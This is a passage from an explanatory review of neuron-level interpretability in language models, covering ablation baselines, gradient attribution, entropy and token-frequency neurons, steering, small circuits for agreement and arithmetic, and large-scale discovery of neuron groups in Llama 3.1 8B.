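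Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, provides some of the measuring equipment for tests like these. Wilam takes no side on whether neurons are the right unit. He is concerned that when researchers report that a neuron responds to a concept, they rarely say what range of text the result applies to, or how much it would change with other text. His method generates the text from a written list of factors, such as length and variable names in the case of code, and draws each at the rate found in a reference corpus. It uses three sets of prompts. In set A the concept is present in its proper role, such as a "for" that starts a loop in Python. In set B the same token appears in another role, such as inside a comment. Set C is ordinary code. For each neuron,

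response = (average activation in A − average activation in B) / spread of activation in C

where the averages and the spread come from the same kind of position in the text. A neuron that averages 3 in A and 1 in B, with an ordinary spread of 0.5, gets a response of 4. Another that averages 5 and 4, with a spread of 2, gets only 0.5, although its raw activations are higher. Before anyone interprets the numbers, Wilam shuffles the A and B labels many times and recomputes them. The real result has to exceed 95% of the shuffled ones.

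He applied this to 188 elements of Python in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model trained on code. Each element gets a list of numbers, one per neuron. The list for "for" shows which neurons respond to "for", but not whether they also respond to anything else. Comparing a single neuron's numbers across all 188 lists would come closer to showing whether it stands for one thing, but only among those elements of Python.

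The method is perhaps most useful for testing recursive generalization, because that is a claim about the order in which a neuron starts responding to different things. If Cammarata is right about the "iy" neuron, earlier checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) should show it responding first to "iy", then to "diy", and only later to "do it yourself". If it responded to "do it yourself" before "diy", his explanation would be wrong for that neuron, however natural the connection seems. Superposition gives no reason to expect a neuron to start responding to related things in that order.

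Such a test needs to separate real changes from noise. Wilam generates every set of prompts twice, with the same core constructions in different surroundings, and measures how far apart the two resulting profiles are:

distance = √(2 × (1 − cosine similarity))

If the two profiles have a cosine of 0.98, the distance between them is 0.2, and that distance is the unit for comparing checkpoints. Two checkpoints whose profiles have a cosine of 0.5 are 1.0 apart, or five units, which is a clear change. If neighbouring checkpoints are less than one unit apart, the comparison can't show that the neuron acquired a meaning between them.

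## How is a neuron's effect on the output tested?

Knowing which text activates a neuron doesn't tell us whether the model depends on the neuron. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) used Tang and colleagues' entropy method to find units in Llama 3.1 8B that were active mainly on one programming language. They then set those units to zero and had the model write programs. Without its JavaScript units, the model solved 47.1% of the JavaScript problems, up from 40.9%. Without its Python units, its Python score fell only from 46.3% to 42.8%, while its JavaScript score fell to 26.0%. The benchmark has 164 problems per language, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the effects of removing the units clearly didn't match what their activations suggested.

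A neuron can be active and still have little effect on the output. Its output weights may be small, later layers may not use the direction it writes in, or other neurons may perform the same function. To find out what a neuron does, researchers have to change its activation and see how the output changes.

### Removing a neuron

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a value that doesn't depend on the current text. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over some reference text, and resample ablation uses its activation on a different text.

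The choice can reverse the result. Suppose a neuron usually sits at 2 and reads 2.1 on this text, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the score of "again":

| Ablation | New activation | Change in the score of "again" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2.1 |
| Mean | 2 | −0.1 |
| Resample, from a text where it reads 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.5 |

The neuron looks important under zero ablation but unimportant under mean ablation. Both results are correct, because the neuron adds a lot to the score but adds nearly the same amount on any text. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) states the general rule for attention heads, whose output can be split into an average and a deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Zero ablation therefore tests whether the model depends on the neuron at all, and mean ablation tests whether it depends on the neuron's response to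 this particular text.

If a neuron's activation has mean μ and standard deviation σ over many texts, the average squared change in the activation is μ² + σ² for zero ablation, σ² for mean ablation and 2σ² for resampling. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, these are 4.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Resampling changes the activation more than mean ablation does because the replacement value also varies.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero has no special status for most components. If a neuron's activation is always near 2, setting it to zero gives later layers inputs they never received in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that this can disrupt components that matter for a task even when the ablated one doesn't. The mean can also be a value the neuron never takes. For example, a neuron whose activation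 is 0 on half of all texts and 4 on the rest has a mean of 2. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares these methods with another, replacing the activation with the constant that harms the model's predictions least.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, measured how much the baseline matters. They ablated randomly chosen units in the attention layers of four models. Mistral 7B normally predicted 60.1% of next tokens correctly. With half of its attention units ablated, the results were:

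| Replacement | Correct next tokens |
|---|---|
| The unit's most common value | 51.3% |
| Mean | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% |
| Resampled from random or generated text | 17.9% to 27.0% |

They suggest that ablation does harm both by removing information and by adding noise, because it moves the model away from its usual internal states. Replacing an activation with any constant removes the same information, so differences between constants would come from the noise. Most attention units have an average activation close to zero, which explains why zero and mean ablation gave such similar results. The results could differ much more for an MLP neuron whose average is far from zero. The resampled values also came from unnatural text, whereas researchers studying a specific task usually resample from a similar prompt.

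The baseline doesn't always change the conclusion. When *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components in GPT-2 Small by their importance for recalling facts, the first MLP layer ranked highest with both zero and mean ablation.

### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Ablating all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time would require that many runs for every text. Attribution estimates all of these effects at once from gradients. A neuron's gradient is the rate at which some measure of the output, such as the score of one token, changes as the neuron's activation rises. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every neuron, and then

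attribution = activation × gradient

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 and its gradient for the score of "again" is −0.2. Its attribution is 3 × −0.2 = −0.6, so the neuron lowers the score by about 0.6. Removing the neuron changes its activation by −3, so the estimated effect on the score is −3 × −0.2 = +0.6. To estimate the effect of mean ablation, researchers subtract the activation from its mean and multiply the result by the gradient. If the mean is 2, the estimate is −1 × −0.2 = +0.2.

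The gradient is the slope at the current activation, and the slope can change as the activation falls to zero. Suppose this neuron affects "again" only through a later ReLU neuron, whose reading is 0.2 × the first neuron's activation − 0.4. The later neuron lowers the score by its own activation. When the first neuron is at 3, the later neuron is at 0.2, and the slope is −0.2 as before. Once the first neuron falls to 2, the later neuron is off, and reducing the first neuron further changes nothing. Removing the first neuron therefore raises the score by only 0.2, a third of the estimate.

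Researchers had suspected that normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer, caused many of these errors. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 models to work with a fixed divisor instead of one that depends on the stream. On 480 prompts, gradient estimates for GPT-2 Small were no more accurate than before. The test used the residual stream rather than single neurons, but the result suggests most of the error comes from other nonlinearities.

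### Direct and total effects

A neuron's direct effect is the change its own vector makes to the token scores, apart from any changes it causes in later layers. Vocabulary projection estimates this. The total effect also includes the changes in later layers, and researchers measure it by ablating the neuron and rerunning the rest of the model. For example, a neuron in an early layer might directly lower the score of "Paris" by 0.1 but activate later neurons that raise it by 1.5, for a total effect of +1.4.

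The two can differ even for neurons in the last layer, which have no later layers to influence. Before the stream reaches the output matrix, a final normalisation divides all of it by a measure of its size, so a neuron that changes that size changes every score. Vocabulary projection leaves out this effect because it treats the divisor as fixed. Baroni and colleagues compared such estimates with the real direct effects of attention heads in GPT-2 Small. The average error was 49% of the average effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%.

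### Entropy neurons

Some neurons act mainly through the final normalisation. Researchers had noticed last-layer neurons in GPT-2 with unusually large output weights but almost no effect on any token in vocabulary projections. Training usually penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how these entropy neurons change the output:

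1. The output matrix of GPT-2 Small turns a stream of 768 numbers into 50,257 token scores. About a dozen directions in the stream have almost no effect on any score.
2. An entropy neuron writes almost entirely along these directions, so it barely changes the scores directly.
3. Its vector makes the stream larger. The final normalisation then divides by a larger number, which shrinks everything else in the stream.
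4. All the token scores move closer together. The model becomes less confident, but its ranking of the tokens hardly changes.

In a simplified example, the stream has length 3 and gives three tokens scores of 4, 2 and 0. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to the stream, so the new length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. After normalisation, the original content is 3/5 of its previous size, and so are the scores. The model converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

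| Token | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 86.7% | 2.4 | 71.8% |
| B | 2 | 11.7% | 1.2 | 21.6% |
| C | 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 6.5% |

The entropy of the prediction, which is higher when the probabilities are more even, rises from 0.44 to 0.75. This kind of neuron can also make the model more confident if its vector cancels part of what the stream already contains along the same directions.

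To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated each neuron twice on 25,600 tokens of web text. In one run, the final normalisation could respond to the change. In the other, they held its divisor at the original value. The effect that remains in the second run is direct in a narrow sense, since it excludes any change in the divisor. The share of the effect that passes through the normalisation is then

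share = 1 − effect with the divisor held fixed / total effect

If ablating a neuron changes the prediction error by 0.05 normally and by 0.01 with the divisor fixed, 80% of the neuron's effect comes through the divisor. In GPT-2 Small, fixing the divisor did not significantly change the effects of 100 random neurons, but it substantially changed the effects of six entropy neurons.

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in seven models, but the mechanism was stronger in some than in others. The share was around 80% in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, and 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. They think differences in architecture and training may be responsible. One candidate is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. A version of Pythia 160M trained with dropout had more of the directions that barely reach the vocabulary than an otherwise identical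 one without it.

The strongest example in GPT-2 Small, neuron 2378 in the last layer, appears to make confident mistakes less severe. Stolfo and colleagues tested this by setting its activation back to its mean whenever it rose higher. The change slightly improved predictions that were already right but made some confident errors much worse. In one text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the error.

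The neuron is also active when text repeats itself. Repetition makes a model's predictions very confident. When the researchers repeated a 100-token passage and suppressed the neuron during the second copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. It fell by at most 20% for repetitions that occurred naturally in web text.

Baroni and colleagues' modified models, which have a constant divisor, provide a further test. If entropy neurons work by changing the divisor, they should have no effect in these models. Mean-ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium affected the prediction error in the original model but not in the modified one. In a control model fine-tuned with ordinary normalisation, the neurons' effect was weaker than in the original but still present. The modified model was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. Together,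 the two papers are strong evidence for the mechanism in GPT-2.

### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues found another kind of neuron that changes confidence, this time by acting on the scores directly. When a model has little idea what comes next, a sensible fallback is to predict each token as often as it occurs in text generally. Token-frequency neurons move the scores along a direction based on these frequencies:

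v(t) = log frequency of token t − average log frequency

Adding a positive multiple of v raises the scores of common tokens and lowers those of rare ones. If one token is 10,000 times as common as another, their entries in v differ by 9.2 (with natural logarithms). A neuron that adds 0.1 × v therefore raises the score of the common token by 0.92 relative to the rare one, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.5.

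To find such neurons, the researchers mean-ablated last-layer neurons in Pythia 410M, whose training text is public. They measured the KL divergence between the token frequencies and the model's prediction, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They then repeated the ablation while holding the scores fixed along v. For some neurons, much of the effect on prediction error disappeared, which indicates that this part of the effect came through token frequency. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, the share that disappeared reached about 60%.

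A neuron's weights alone can mislead about its effect on the output. When the activation of neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M rises, the model's predictions move closer to the general token frequencies, even though the neuron's output weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so suppressing them brings the predictions closer to the real frequencies.

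### When a large effect is hard to interpret

Yin and colleagues also ablated 14,304 "language-agnostic" units of Llama 3.1 8B, or 1.044% of the units they counted, some of which were in attention layers. The model's score fell to 0% in all five programming languages. They did not ablate randomly chosen units for comparison, so the result does not show that these units hold the model's general knowledge of programming.

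They did run one for a similar set. A second selection method, based on the size of each unit's activation times its gradient, picked out 12,087 language-agnostic units and 315 units specific to the language Go. The table gives the share of problems for which at least one of three attempts passed every test:

| Units set to zero | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 49.4% | 46.3% | 34.8% | 40.9% |
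| 12,087 language-agnostic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12,087 random | 14.6% | 16.5% | 21.3% | 8.0% | 12.4% |
| 315 Go-specific | 38.4% | 49.4% | 44.5% | 4.3% | 43.9% |
| 315 random | 42.7% | 53.7% | 48.2% | 32.9% | 42.7% |

Zeroing 12,087 random units removed between 54% and 77% of the model's programming performance, while zeroing the chosen units removed all of it. The choice of units therefore matters, but most of the drop to 0% isn't specific to the chosen units.

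General damage remains a plausible explanation for the rest. A model that could no longer write a coherent sentence would also score 0% on code, and Yin and colleagues tested these ablations only on code. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found that zeroing a few units can cause this kind of collapse. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, a close relative of Yin and colleagues' model, zeroing five units raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text from 11 to about 1.5 million. Many of their units aren't MLP neurons.

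The collapse can also be sudden. Qin and colleagues zeroed critical units in a 70-billion-parameter model and asked it for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 74% with one unit zeroed, 46% with two, and 0.0005% with three.

Random controls would almost never reveal such units. Five particular units would all fall within a random 1% of a model's units about once in ten billion draws, but a set chosen for strong effects in every language could easily include them. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) describes a similar problem in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images and text. Separate searches for critical neurons in ten object categories all found the same five. Without them, the model produced only end-of-text markers, even when the input contained no image. Someone who had tested only one category might have concluded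 that these neurons were specific to that kind of object.

The Go result is much better evidence of a specific role. Removing 315 units nearly eliminated the model's ability to write Go but left its ability in the other languages roughly intact, apart from a drop in C++. Removing 315 random units did little harm to Go. To make a comparable case for the language-agnostic units, researchers would need to show that the model could still write ordinary English without them. They could also repeat the experiment with mean ablation and choose random controls with similar average activations.

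A result of no effect needs care too, because ablating one neuron may change little if others carry the same information.

### Steering

Ablation tests whether the model relies on a neuron. Steering forces the neuron's activation up or down while the model generates text, to test whether the neuron can change the output. The two tests can give different results. For example, Qin and colleagues cite work on "super-neurons", which strongly change a model's behaviour when amplified but have only a modest effect when switched off.

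A strong push may take the model outside its normal range. Suppose the stream has length 10, a neuron's output weights have length 0.5 and are at right angles to the stream, and its activation in ordinary text never exceeds 4:

| Activation | Length of the added vector | New length of the stream | Size of the original content after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 10.2 | 98% |
| 20 | 10 | 14.1 | 71% |
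| 100 | 50 | 51.0 | 20% |

At an activation of 100, later layers receive mostly the neuron's own vector and little information about the text. If the model then repeats one word endlessly, that is the effect of a single vector dominating the residual stream, and it may have little to do with what the neuron does at an activation of 4. A neuron might also appear to reduce the model's confidence only because any large vector shrinks the rest of the stream.

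Stolfo and colleagues raise a related concern about earlier work on entropy neurons, which artificially increased the neurons' activations without examining their effects on ordinary text. Their own method holds a neuron's activation down to its mean, which keeps it within its usual range. Researchers who steer can similarly choose values the neuron actually takes, test the positive and negative poles of a gated neuron separately, and compare the result with that of a random vector of the same length. These precautions matter even more when researchers steer every neuron of a model in turn, because the same change in activation may be ordinary for one neuron and extreme for another.

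## How do small groups of neurons carry out a computation?

Most of what a language model does takes more than one neuron. A circuit is the set of components that a model uses for a particular task. Researchers can't find circuits by trying every combination of neurons, because Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion pairs, even before counting larger groups. Instead, they either start from a task and trace the neurons involved in it, or look for neurons that are repeatedly important together.

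### A small circuit for subject-verb agreement

Until recently, most detailed work on circuits used SAE features, because researchers believed a circuit of neurons would be much larger and harder to interpret. Arora and colleagues found that two choices of method accounted for the difference in size.

Earlier comparisons of neuron circuits with SAE circuits treated the entries of an MLP layer's output as its neurons. Using the neurons' activations instead closed much of the gap in size, although the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger.

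The other was the attribution method. Earlier work mostly used Integrated Gradients, which averages a unit's gradient at several points between a baseline activation and the real one. This accounts for gradients that change between those points, but it took ten backward passes in this comparison and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues replaced it with relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one backward pass. RelP treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier while computing the gradient. For example, it holds the normalisation's divisor and the attention weights at their values on the current text.

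RelP also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two readings, as it does in a gated neuron. If the readings are 2 and 3, their product is 6. Multiplying each reading by its full gradient would credit each with 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients credits each with 3, so the credits add up to the product.

Arora and colleagues tested the circuits on sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model should continue with "have" and not "has". Let m be the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one. They mean-ablated different sets of units and computed two measures:

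faithfulness = (m with only the circuit left − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

completeness = (m with the circuit ablated − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

Suppose m is 4.2 in the full model, 0.2 with everything ablated, 3.8 with only the circuit left and 0.6 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then (3.8 − 0.2) / (4.2 − 0.2) = 0.9, and completeness is (0.6 − 0.2) / (4.2 − 0.2) = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model should not be able to do the task without it.

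With RelP, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly perfect values on both measures, and roughly 100 are enough to control the model's choice of verb, according to the paper's abstract. SAE circuits were no smaller. A neuron at two token positions counts as two units. The counts include only MLP neurons, so the attention layers were still working normally.

The set of connections needed is much larger than the set of neurons. When Arora and colleagues also pruned the connections between the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 of them to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

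### From Dallas to Austin

They also traced how the model answers a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They used RelP to pick out 257 neurons in the chat version of the model. After reading Transluce's automatic descriptions of these neurons, they chose 23 that seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic had reported the same six categories in a different model, using learned features instead of neurons.

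Multiplying the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except the "state" group. The changes fitted the groups' labels. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

This shows that the five groups affect the answer, but the researchers picked the neurons by their descriptions and chose a separate factor for each group. The test also doesn't show what the other 234 neurons contribute. A more systematic test scaled the activation of one "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions about different cities. This could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of them. The neuron therefore seems to matter for the step from a state to its capital, not only for Texas.

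### Twenty-eight neurons that add

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds six to eight, the number for August, to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Although it represents the months as a circle, it doesn't find the answer by moving six steps around it.

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a few directions in the residual stream that carry one piece of information, such as the starting month. Just before layer 18's MLP, they could replace either input of a calendar or clock question with one copied from another prompt, and the model gave the corresponding answer more than 95% of the time. Just after the MLP, replacing an input no longer worked reliably, but they could replace the result. The model evidently combines the two inputs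 in that MLP.

They then copied results between tasks. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as often as it normally gets such questions right. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem, it often answered 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of these transfers from months to addition gave the expected number, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although the answer to both is March. This is hard to explain unless the model computes an ordinary sum first.

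Feucht and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible by measuring how much of each neuron's output vector lies along the directions that carry the result. Twenty-eight of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18 passed their threshold for addition. All but one of the neurons that passed for months, weekdays or hours were among those 28.

The neurons represent a number as positions on several dials, each of which goes round once for every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 units. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22:

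| Units per turn | Position of 22 | Distance from 22 to 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 144° | 72° |
| 10 | 72° | 36° |
| 20 | 36° | 18° |
| 50 | 158.4° | 7.2° |
| 100 | 79.2° | 3.6° |

The 100-unit dial can distinguish 22 from 62, but it puts 22 and 23 in almost the same place. The 2-unit dial separates odd numbers from even ones, so it can distinguish 22 from 23 but not from 24. Two of the 28 neurons serve the 2-unit dial. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed only those two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring numbers that were odd when the correct answer was even, or even when it was odd.

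Each neuron writes mainly to one dial, and the neurons that write to the same dial set its position together. In a simplified case with two neurons, one writing horizontally and the other vertically, activations of −0.81 and 0.59 would set the dial to 144°. Negative activations are therefore as informative as positive ones. Reversing the sign of all 28 activations cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 3%, a larger drop than setting them to zero caused.

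Many of these neurons also use gating to combine the two inputs. In the hours task, the gate reading of neuron 8887, one of the neurons for the 5-unit dial, responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five. Its linear reading responds when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The activation is the product of the two readings, so it is large only when both conditions hold, as in 15:00 plus six hours. By Feucht and colleagues' criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons divide the inputs between their two readings in this task.

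They tested the group by zeroing either these 28 neurons or all the other neurons in the same MLP layer. The figures for months, weekdays and hours cover additions of up to one full cycle:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 left in layer 18 | Without the 28 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
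| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

The 28 neurons thus account for most of the layer 18 MLP's contribution to these tasks, though the rest of the model was intact throughout. The researchers chose the threshold by eye, and it may have excluded some neurons for the larger dials, since the addition errors in the second column came mostly from large numbers.

The result depends somewhat on wording. When the hours question was about the time of a flight, normal accuracy was 39%. It fell to 20% with only the 28 neurons left and to 23% with those neurons removed, so the group was not sufficient for this wording. Feucht and colleagues did not study subtraction, other models, or how later layers turn 14 into February.

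### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics?

An earlier paper, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each make some answers more likely. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it promotes the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the scores of the correct answer, 158, and many wrong answers. Other neurons promote other sets of numbers, and 158 gets the highest score because more neurons promote it.

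Nikankin and colleagues studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models. In Llama 3 8B, they found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce most of the model's performance on any one operation. They plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the problem and compared the pattern with a list of rules, such as "the first number is even" or "the result lies in this range". They counted a neuron as matching a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped enough with those the rule covers, and 91% of the most important neurons matched at least one rule.

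Zeroing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. The effect on other problems was usually smaller. The drop was only partial because several rules support the answer to each problem, and some neurons miss cases that their rule should cover.

Much of the conflict comes from describing similar neurons in different ways. A neuron that is active when a sum ends in 4 follows a rule of the kind Nikankin and colleagues list, and it also fits a dial with ten units per turn. They knew of work describing numbers with such repeating patterns, and considered the patterns part of a more complex mechanism. But the 28 neurons are more organised than the word "bag" suggests. Neurons for the same dial combine to give a position on it, and the model can use the resulting sum for ordinary addition or for a date. An unordered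 set of rules would give no reason to expect that copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months could produce February.

The dial account has been tested too narrowly to replace the heuristics as a general explanation of arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues examined one layer and one operation, mostly on numbers up to 100. Nikankin and colleagues covered four operations and results up to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B, and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Both accounts could be right about different parts of the model. Layer 18 might contain a compact adder, while less orderly neurons elsewhere promote particular answers.

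### Finding groups without choosing a task

All of these studies began with a task that people had chosen, so they could only find groups for tasks somebody had thought of. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched for groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly uses together. Like Feucht and colleagues' study, the work comes largely from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in readable neurons. Their method has four steps:

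1. Attribution: on each of about ten million prompts, estimate every neuron's effect on the most likely next token, using activation × gradient at the last position. Keep the five neurons with the largest effects in each of the first 30 layers.
2. Graph: link two neurons if they appear together in these lists unusually often.
3. Clustering: divide the graph into groups with many strong links inside them, using an algorithm called Leiden. Repeat this at six settings, from coarse to fine, and keep groups of up to 128 neurons.
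4. Testing: switch neurons off on another ten million prompts to check whether each group is necessary and sufficient.

The second step has to allow for neurons that are important on many prompts. Suppose two neurons each appear on the lists for 10,000 of the ten million prompts. By chance they would appear together about 10 times, with a standard deviation of about 3, so 50 times would be very unusual. If each appeared on the lists for 100,000 prompts, they would appear together about 1,000 times by chance, and 1,050 times would not be surprising. Shilov and colleagues kept only links at least eight standard deviations above chance.

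They also set aside 17 "always-on" neurons, which appeared in the lists for more than 20% of prompts. These neurons seem to matter for many kinds of predictions, so they don't help identify a group with a specific function.

For each group, Shilov and colleagues choose some of the layers it spans, zero neurons there at the last position, and measure the KL divergence between the original and the new predictions. A group has to pass three tests on the same prompt and the same layers:

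| Test | Neurons set to zero | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons except the always-on ones | At least 0.7 |

The last test checks that the model needs the MLP neurons in those layers at all, because otherwise any group would appear sufficient. If the model was originally certain of one token, a KL divergence of 0.2 (using natural logarithms) would mean that the token's probability had fallen to 82%, and 0.7 would mean that it had fallen to 50%.

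The method found thousands of groups. One group of nine neurons helps choose between "is" and "are" after "there". Another, with seven neurons, copies names from earlier in the text. A pair in layer 29 suppresses the word "fraction". GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, classified 5,281 of the groups and put 42% under common phrases and 3% under grammar. But the grammar groups applied widely, and accounted for 15% of the prompts that any of these groups explained.

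### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One group makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel sound after "an". It has six neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Without them, the model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". The full group passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of those prompts ended in the article "an".

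Those prompts can't show how often the group matters after "an", because the tests had selected them. Shilov and colleagues therefore drew 8,000 new prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group passed on them, and intervened in the six layers:

| Neurons set to zero | Median KL divergence | Average change in probability of the original top token |
|---|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except the four always-on neurons in these layers | 3.15 | 0.38 |
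| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers, ten are nearly enough for this prediction. Zeroing six random neurons had almost no effect. Oddly, removing only the six key neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in these layers. Perhaps the remaining neurons promote likely words whether or not they fit after "an", and do harm when nothing counteracts them. The six key neurons made little difference on a small share of prompts, such as "to give you an", where the phrase itself strongly suggests "example".

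Shilov and colleagues then took 100 prompts on which the group had passed the tests and tried all 64 combinations of its members. All the other neurons in the six layers stayed at zero, apart from the always-on ones:

| Members left on | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
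| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 can carry out most of the computation alone, yet removing only that neuron has almost no effect. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another.

When a model is nearly certain of a word, removing one of the neurons that favor it barely changes the probability, even if removing all of them would change it a lot. Suppose, as a made-up example, that six neurons each raise the score of "essential" by 2 relative to "crucial", and that these are the only two candidates. With all six neurons, the difference is 12 and the probability of "essential" is 99.999%. With five, the difference is 10 and the probability is still 99.995%. With none, it is 50%.

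If researchers had ablated the neurons in this group one at a time, they would have concluded that none of them mattered. A neuron can therefore have a role even if ablating it alone has little effect. Zeroing the French neuron in Gurnee and colleagues' largest model barely affected predictions of French text, and other neurons may have taken over, although nobody has shown this. A large effect is more informative. Removing one layer 23 neuron from the group that copies names raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so some groups do depend on a single member.

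### How much do the groups explain?

Shilov and colleagues count a prompt as explained if at least one group passes all three tests on it in at least one layer. This is a partial explanation, because the attention layers and all the other MLP layers are still working normally. The share of held-out prompts depends on how much they require:

| Requirement | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| At least one layer | 10.3% |
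| At least four layers | 8.7% |
| At least twelve layers | 3.3% |
| At least one layer, with no more than 16 neurons in the group | 6.7% |

Some groups will pass by luck, because there are thousands of them and many combinations of layers to try. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled neurons between groups while keeping each neuron in its own layer. In a separate experiment with one million prompts, the shuffled groups explained 2.9% and the real groups 9.9%. The real groups clearly did better than chance, but chance could still account for a good part of the 10.3%.

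The search could have missed groups for several reasons. It covers only the last token position, so it can't find a group in which some neurons read the numbers in "2+5=" as they appear and others add them at the end. At each setting, the clustering puts a neuron in only one group, even if the model uses it for several jobs. A computation that is rare in the ten million prompts may also leave too few links to find. Common behaviours are easier to discover, which may be partly why so many of the groups handle stock phrases.

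For these reasons, the unexplained 90% isn't evidence that the model handles those prompts without small groups of neurons. A prompt can also fail because no set of layers the researchers tested was necessary for the prediction. The figure also doesn't show whether individual neurons have one meaning, since every neuron in a large group could have a clear meaning.

We can't assume that the group for "an" is typical. Most predictions still have no explanation of this kind, and collecting more of the same text probably won't change that, since coverage was almost as high with one million prompts as with ten million. Some computations may need groups larger than the limit of 128 neurons. Arora and colleagues' agreement circuit has about 200, although their count includes neurons at several token positions.

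## Do separately trained models learn the same neurons?

Before training, a model's weights are random numbers, which a program generates from a value called a seed. Suppose neuron 500 in one model starts out slightly more responsive to commas than the rest of its layer. Training may strengthen that response until the neuron detects commas. With a different seed, neuron 2,310 may start out more responsive to commas instead, and neuron 500 may come to do something else. Training doesn't push two models towards the same numbering, so to find out whether both have a comma neuron, researchers run the same text through both and compare the activations.

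### Matching neurons by correlation

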